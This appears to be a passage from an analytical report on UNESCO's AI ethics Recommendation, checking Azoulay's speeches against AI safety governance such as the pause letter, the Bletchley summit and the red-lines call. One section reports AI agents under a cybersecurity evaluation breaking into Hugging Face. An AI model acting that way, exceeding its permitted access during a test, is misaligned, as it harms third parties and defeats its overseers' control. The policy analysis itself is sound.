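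Training judges is a sensible way for UNESCO to use a non-binding text, because a judge who understands how a biased system works may apply existing discrimination law to it better. Whether the training achieved this depends on how long it lasted and what the judges learned, and we can't determine either from the number of participants. A UN scientific panel made the same point about AI capacity in November 2026. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's view that training numbers "tell only part of the story", alongside factors such as expertise and relevant data.

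### Influence on the African Union and ASEAN

Azoulay's claim about the African Union is the better supported of the two. She told the Board that UNESCO had "worked closely" (*travaillé étroitement*) with the African Union on its first continental AI strategy, a five-year plan starting in 2025. Nation Thailand later paraphrased her Bangkok speech as saying that the Recommendation had "inspired" the strategy. Records can show that UNESCO helped with the strategy, but testing whether the Recommendation inspired it would require comparing the strategy with earlier drafts or with what African governments already wanted.

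In the speech as reported, Azoulay said UNESCO had influenced ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, but she didn't name a provision that came from UNESCO. ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, sent a recorded speech to the same forum. His *Recorded Remarks at the 3rd UNESCO Global Forum* lists the guide, an expanded version of it and a "responsible AI roadmap" as ASEAN initiatives for innovation, growth and the digital economy. This doesn't rule out UNESCO's influence, since a regional body would naturally present its guides as its own. Azoulay had firmer evidence of interest in the region, as seven of the ten ASEAN states were using the RAM.

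### Is it the only global framework?

Azoulay told the Board that the Recommendation was the "only text of universal scope" on AI ethics (*seul texte de portée universelle*). In Bangkok she still called it the only global ethical framework. The Kranj press release went further, calling it the world's first and only "normative framework" on AI.

The press release is wrong, because the OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, more than two years before UNESCO's vote. On web pages such as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the OECD advertises them as the first standard on trustworthy AI from an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, so its principles are not universal and do not contradict Azoulay's narrower claim.

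The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is a more serious competitor, and its head spoke at the same opening in Kranj. In *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Pejčinović Burić (2024) described a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that would bind the states that ratify it. The United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia were among the non-European countries at the negotiations, and any state would be able to apply the result, which she described as "Made in Europe, but open to the world". The convention opened for signature in September 2024, a month before Azoulay's speech to the Board. It has far fewer participants than the Recommendation but, unlike the Recommendation, is legally binding.

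The UN General Assembly poses the strongest challenge to her claim that the Recommendation is the only universal text, because its membership is as wide as UNESCO's. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. In September 2024, UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI among other subjects. Azoulay praised the Compact for giving the Recommendation's principles wider reach, some eleven pages before she made the claim in the same Board speech.

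She could have defended the more modest claim that the Recommendation was the most detailed ethical standard for AI that nearly all states had adopted. It is more detailed than the Assembly's resolution, is specifically about ethics, and brings a duty to report. "Only" suggests that governments have no alternative, which has become less true since she left office. A new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

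### 193 states or 194

According to Nation Thailand, Azoulay said in Bangkok that all 194 member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021. The correct number is 193, as UN News reported at the time. UNESCO's partners still used that figure in 2025, for instance in UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time of the vote and rejoined only in July 2023, according to Particle.news' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*. UNESCO had 194 members by the time of the speech, so either Azoulay or the reporter applied the current membership to the earlier vote.

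Although the figure is off by only one, the error matters because it counts the United States as a supporter of a text it never voted for. The United States did show some interest after rejoining UNESCO. An American official sat on the panel in Kranj where governments described how ready they were.

That interest did not last, and on 22 July 2025, four weeks after the Bangkok speech, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) quotes Azoulay calling the decision "regrettable" but "anticipated". The U.S. State Department (2025) cited, among other reasons, the admission of Palestine and UNESCO's "outsized focus" on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda". Those goals had been part of Azoulay's 2019 case for a text on AI.

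The United States remains a full member of UNESCO until its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. It had shown no sign of reversing its decision by 30 September, when *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 环球网, still listed UNESCO among the bodies the country was leaving. From January, the United States will again have no vote in UNESCO and no duty to report on what it has done about the Recommendation.

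## How do the speeches relate to governance aimed at AI safety?

Azoulay mostly treated AI as something that people build carelessly or use badly. Safety-focused governance is narrower and aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable systems, whether through misuse or because humans lose control of them. She addressed that subject most clearly in her May 2019 talk, where she began with films and books about the fear that humanity's own creation will overtake it. She noted that even the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted that AI could destroy the world. She then said that people must answer the essential ethical questions raised by existing AI before they think about AI that is self-aware and "strong", a term that usually means a machine with intelligence as general as a person's.

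Her examples of those questions included who decides which priorities and values go into an algorithm, and how far to extend a machine's autonomy and its power to make decisions. The second is a safety question by almost any definition, so she was putting off only the part of the subject that concerned machines nobody had yet built.

There is a good case for her addressing present problems before strong AI. In 2019 biased and opaque systems were already affecting people, while nobody knew when strong AI would arrive or how it would work. Rules for it would have been guesswork, and 193 governments would have struggled to agree on them. Working on the early questions also prepares countries for the later ones, because a country that cannot determine who is liable for a faulty diagnostic system is unlikely to manage it for a far more capable machine.

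Her order is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't work if governments must finish one step before beginning the next. Societies never finish arguing about whose values a machine should carry, so a government that waits for agreement will never move on. Preparation is also slow. UNESCO took more than four years to produce the Recommendation and its first tools. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2023) warned that AI would never again move as slowly as it did that day. Some of the work also doesn't carry over, since checking a hiring system for bias reveals very little about whether an autonomous agent will stay within its limits.

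By pairing "strong" with "self-aware", she also made the danger look more remote than it was. A system that is good at its task and finds a way around its restrictions can do serious damage whether or not it is conscious.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and on developers and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. According to ArtDependence's *Artificial Intelligence*, thousands of technology leaders and researchers signed it, worried about harm from a future artificial general intelligence.

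UNESCO replied on 30 March by calling on governments to apply the Recommendation at once. The fullest version of Azoulay's statement is in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Calls on Governments to Implement Global Ethical Framework on Artificial Intelligence*. She called stronger ethical rules for AI "the challenge of our time", said it was "high time" for national strategies and regulations, and added that "we have to walk the talk", but she took no position on the halt.

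Like the letter's signatories, UNESCO wanted more than industry self-regulation, which it called "clearly not sufficient". But the harms it listed were discrimination, stereotyping, disinformation and threats to privacy, personal data, and human and environmental rights. It did not list loss of control, the concern that had led many people to sign the letter.

A six-month halt would have affected a handful of laboratories within days, whereas Azoulay's remedy went through national governments, which were to report to UNESCO every four years. More than 40 countries were then working with UNESCO on AI, but probably few of them had a laboratory able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Laws would have stayed in force after the halt ended, however, so even a successful halt would have needed something like the national regulation she was asking for.

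News reports differ on the source of one claim from that day, that the Recommendation provides "all necessary safeguards". Fox News attributed it to UNESCO's press release and quoted Azoulay without it. China Daily put nearly the same words inside its quotation of her. The longer quotation in Media Rights Agenda also lacks them, so China Daily most likely combined the release and the quotation. The claim is therefore better treated as UNESCO's than as hers, although her own staff issued it.

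Later in 2023, UNESCO itself added to those safeguards with a policy paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. ArtDependence reported that the paper proposed a procedure for dealing with the models' risks at each stage of a project. Publishing it was sensible, but hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2021 text already had everything necessary.

### Are all the necessary safeguards there?

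The Recommendation contains a good deal on safety. Under its principle of safety and security, unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack should be prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life. No technology meets a standard of elimination, so in practice a regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept. Under the principle of proportionality, AI should be used only as far as a legitimate aim requires, with risk assessment and preventive measures wherever harm may occur.

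Under other clauses, "final human determination should apply" to decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. Humans may choose to cede control to a system "in limited contexts", but that choice and ultimate responsibility remain theirs. The ethical impact assessments are meant to identify risks before they cause harm.

Two provisions of UNESCO's Recommendation come closer to current safety proposals than Azoulay's speeches do. The first asks states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge a system objectively. Two years later, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records agreement on much the same idea, common international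 safety standards that are scientifically measurable. UNESCO had the idea first, but the Recommendation gives no organisation the job of writing the standards.

The second is in the chapter on the environment. It calls for applying the precautionary principle unless there is evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect or that the safeguards around it justify using it. Read broadly, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. But because it appears in the environment chapter, a government could just as easily read it as a rule about environmental harm.

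The duties in the text depend mainly on a system's effects on people and their rights. The text has no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided, at which extra duties begin. It never mentions general AI, and it uses the word "existential" only once, in a sentence about humanity's need for a healthy environment. The passage on the long term warns that AI could challenge humans' "special sense of experience and agency", which is a concern about how people see themselves.

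There is also no clause on loss of control. The closest clause, on ceding control, assumes that people hand over control deliberately and does not cover a system that takes more control than it was given.

At Bletchley, by contrast, participants discussed "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment, perhaps once it reached a certain capability. They also discussed letting governments test models early in training, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. These suggestions bound nobody, so the two texts differ in what they address rather than in their force.

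The gaps in the Recommendation are understandable, because governments finished it a year before ChatGPT appeared. They were much harder to overlook by March 2023, when UNESCO was answering a letter about the systems that the Recommendation does not single out. The claim of "all necessary safeguards" was wrong, at least for those systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A case from July 2026 shows how far the clauses reach. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

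The Recommendation covers such an event whether or not the agents were on the market, because it applies from the research stage onwards. OpenAI counts as an "AI actor", so under the principle of safety and security it should prevent unwanted harm. OpenAI could not shift liability to the agents, because the Recommendation always leaves it with people or organisations.

Several duties would have helped investigators afterwards. Companies should monitor every phase of a system's life and keep it auditable and traceable, which in this case means keeping records that let an outsider reconstruct what the agents did. States should protect whistleblowers, ensure that someone investigates and redresses the harm, and back this with strong enforcement.

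The clauses on prevention fit this case much less well. The duty to test risky systems before release extends to tests "in real-world conditions if needed". The drafters treated testing as the safeguard, but here the harm occurred during a test, and the Recommendation has no rule on how to contain a system while it is being tested. The clause on final human determination doesn't help much, since it works only if the decision reaches a human. A capability threshold might have helped by requiring stronger isolation for any agent skilled enough at hacking.

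None of this could have taken effect without American law, and by then the United States was already withdrawing from UNESCO.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

UNESCO had a small part in the summits where governments discussed these dangers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley, includes UNESCO among seven multilateral organisations but names no individuals. The best-documented UN contribution there came from Guterres, whose position was close to Azoulay's. He said that AI's risks demand new solutions, but "they do not demand new principles". The chair's summary mentions UNESCO once in its account of inclusion, as one of several places where discussion could continue.

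UNESCO had no listed delegation of its own at the next summit, in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations under multilateral organisations, though somebody from the UN may have raised UNESCO's work.

Azoulay may well have spoken in Paris during the AI Action Summit of February 2025, but the accounts cited here give no basis for attributing a position on AI safety to her there. Orbicom's *Unesco AI ACTION SUMMIT* (2025) announced an official UNESCO side event on ethics and governance for 11 February. UNESCO also brought together ministers from eleven countries, including Peru, Nigeria, Rwanda and Thailand, to compare their experience of adapting policies and training people, in a session called "Preparing AI for the World, Preparing the World for AI". The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines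 Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025) doesn't quote Azoulay. It reports mainly what the Philippine science secretary told the session, including that the country had trained more than 49,000 people in data science and AI. UNRIC's preview of the summit, *Artificial intelligence*, names Guterres and his communications chief, Melissa Fleming, as UN participants.

The summit's final statement suited her programme anyway. Between Bletchley and Paris, the summits had shifted toward Azoulay's priorities more than she had shifted toward theirs. The version of the statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website acknowledges the Recommendation among existing initiatives and stresses the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity. It also calls for AI that is safe and secure, in a list that starts with human rights.

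### Do ethics and safety compete?

The reactions to these summits are the best evidence that the two agendas compete for ministers' limited time. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions called Bletchley "a missed opportunity" because it had excluded workers and others whom AI directly affects. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also called Paris a missed opportunity, but because it had given too little attention to the technology's growing security risks.

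UNESCO's reply to the pause letter fits this view. UNESCO responded to a warning about the most powerful AI systems by directing attention to discrimination and privacy. Those are serious problems, but a government could have followed all of UNESCO's advice without addressing the letter's warning.

Participants at Bletchley, however, mostly held that work on frontier risks "is not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and the UK government recorded many calls to deal with both at once. The Hugging Face case lends some support to this view. Independent auditors, traceable records and protected whistleblowers are useful against both a biased welfare system and an agent that breaks out of a test, so a country that builds these institutions to deal with the first problem can also use them for the second.

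But ethics and safety overlap only in part. In comments that the University of Oxford (2023) published after the Bletchley summit, one researcher listed dangers ranging from bias in public services to easier access to biochemical weapons, and said that they "all require different solutions". This seems right, because one regulator can handle both kinds of danger but needs different tests and experts for each, and somebody has to pay for them. Ethics and safety compete for a place on a country's agenda and for its budget, even though they support each other when it builds institutions.

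More recent statements often combine AI safety with fair access to AI. Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) links control and inequality in its headline. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, opens with advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

### Red lines

In September 2025, two months before Azoulay left office, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, published a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, and to enforce those limits robustly. Their examples included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval.

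The examples also included social scoring and mass surveillance, which the Recommendation already rejects. UNESCO's member states had therefore agreed to something like a red line in 2021, though no inspector checks for compliance.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Azoulay, March 2023 | Red-lines call, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, then governments | UNESCO's member states | Governments |
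| Request | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 | Apply the Recommendation nationally | Agree internationally on prohibitions |
| Timing | At once, for at least six months | At once, with reports every four years | By the end of 2026 |
| Enforcement | A government moratorium if laboratories refused | Whatever each state chose to enact | Part of the agreement |

The deeper difference is about where harm comes from. Azoulay said in 2019 that an AI is nothing other than the project it serves. If so, rules for the people who run the project are enough. A ban on self-copying systems is based on the idea that an AI may do something that wasn't part of anyone's project, and that developers must be able to rule this out in advance. Azoulay's view is still correct about responsibility, since somebody built the system and chose to run it. But it was an incomplete account of how a capable agent can behave,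 and the break-in of July 2026 is a good counterexample.

### UNESCO's language in 2026

Azoulay's successor, Khaled El Enany, has gone further than she did in the 2019 talk. In an AFP interview published by Noovo Info on 18 September 2026 as *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026), he said that AI risked getting out of control "if we don't intervene". He was giving his own view, after months of incidents and warnings from researchers and company leaders, whereas Azoulay had attributed that fear to films, books and a prediction by Hawking. El Enany also called the recent debate "very positive".

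El Enany spoke a week before Pope Leo XIV was due at UNESCO's headquarters, and he called the pope an "indispensable partner". In May the pope had published an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, that called for "disarming" AI to stop it from dominating humans. This was a stronger position on loss of control than UNESCO's partners had usually taken.

In the rest of the interview, El Enany sounded much like Azoulay. He called AI an extraordinary tool that needs ethical, inclusive and equitable governance, and regretted that many countries want the technology but have no part in making it. He said UNESCO was working with more than 80 governments to prepare them for AI. He wanted it to be a "moderator" of the global debate, a role that involves convening rather than inspection.

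The Global Forum in Riyadh, held the same week, showed a similar mixture. Delegates discussed how to align AI development with safety and responsibility requirements, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. Ministers then adopted a joint declaration behind closed doors. It calls for "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI, continued reliance on the 2021 Recommendation, and more help for developing countries, especially in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

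UNESCO's Recommendation already included safety and security among its ten principles. The reported passages of the declaration contain no capability threshold, no rule for testing dangerous systems and no plan to revise the Recommendation. UNESCO's head now talks about losing control of AI, but the Recommendation, which member states still rely on, has no clause about it.
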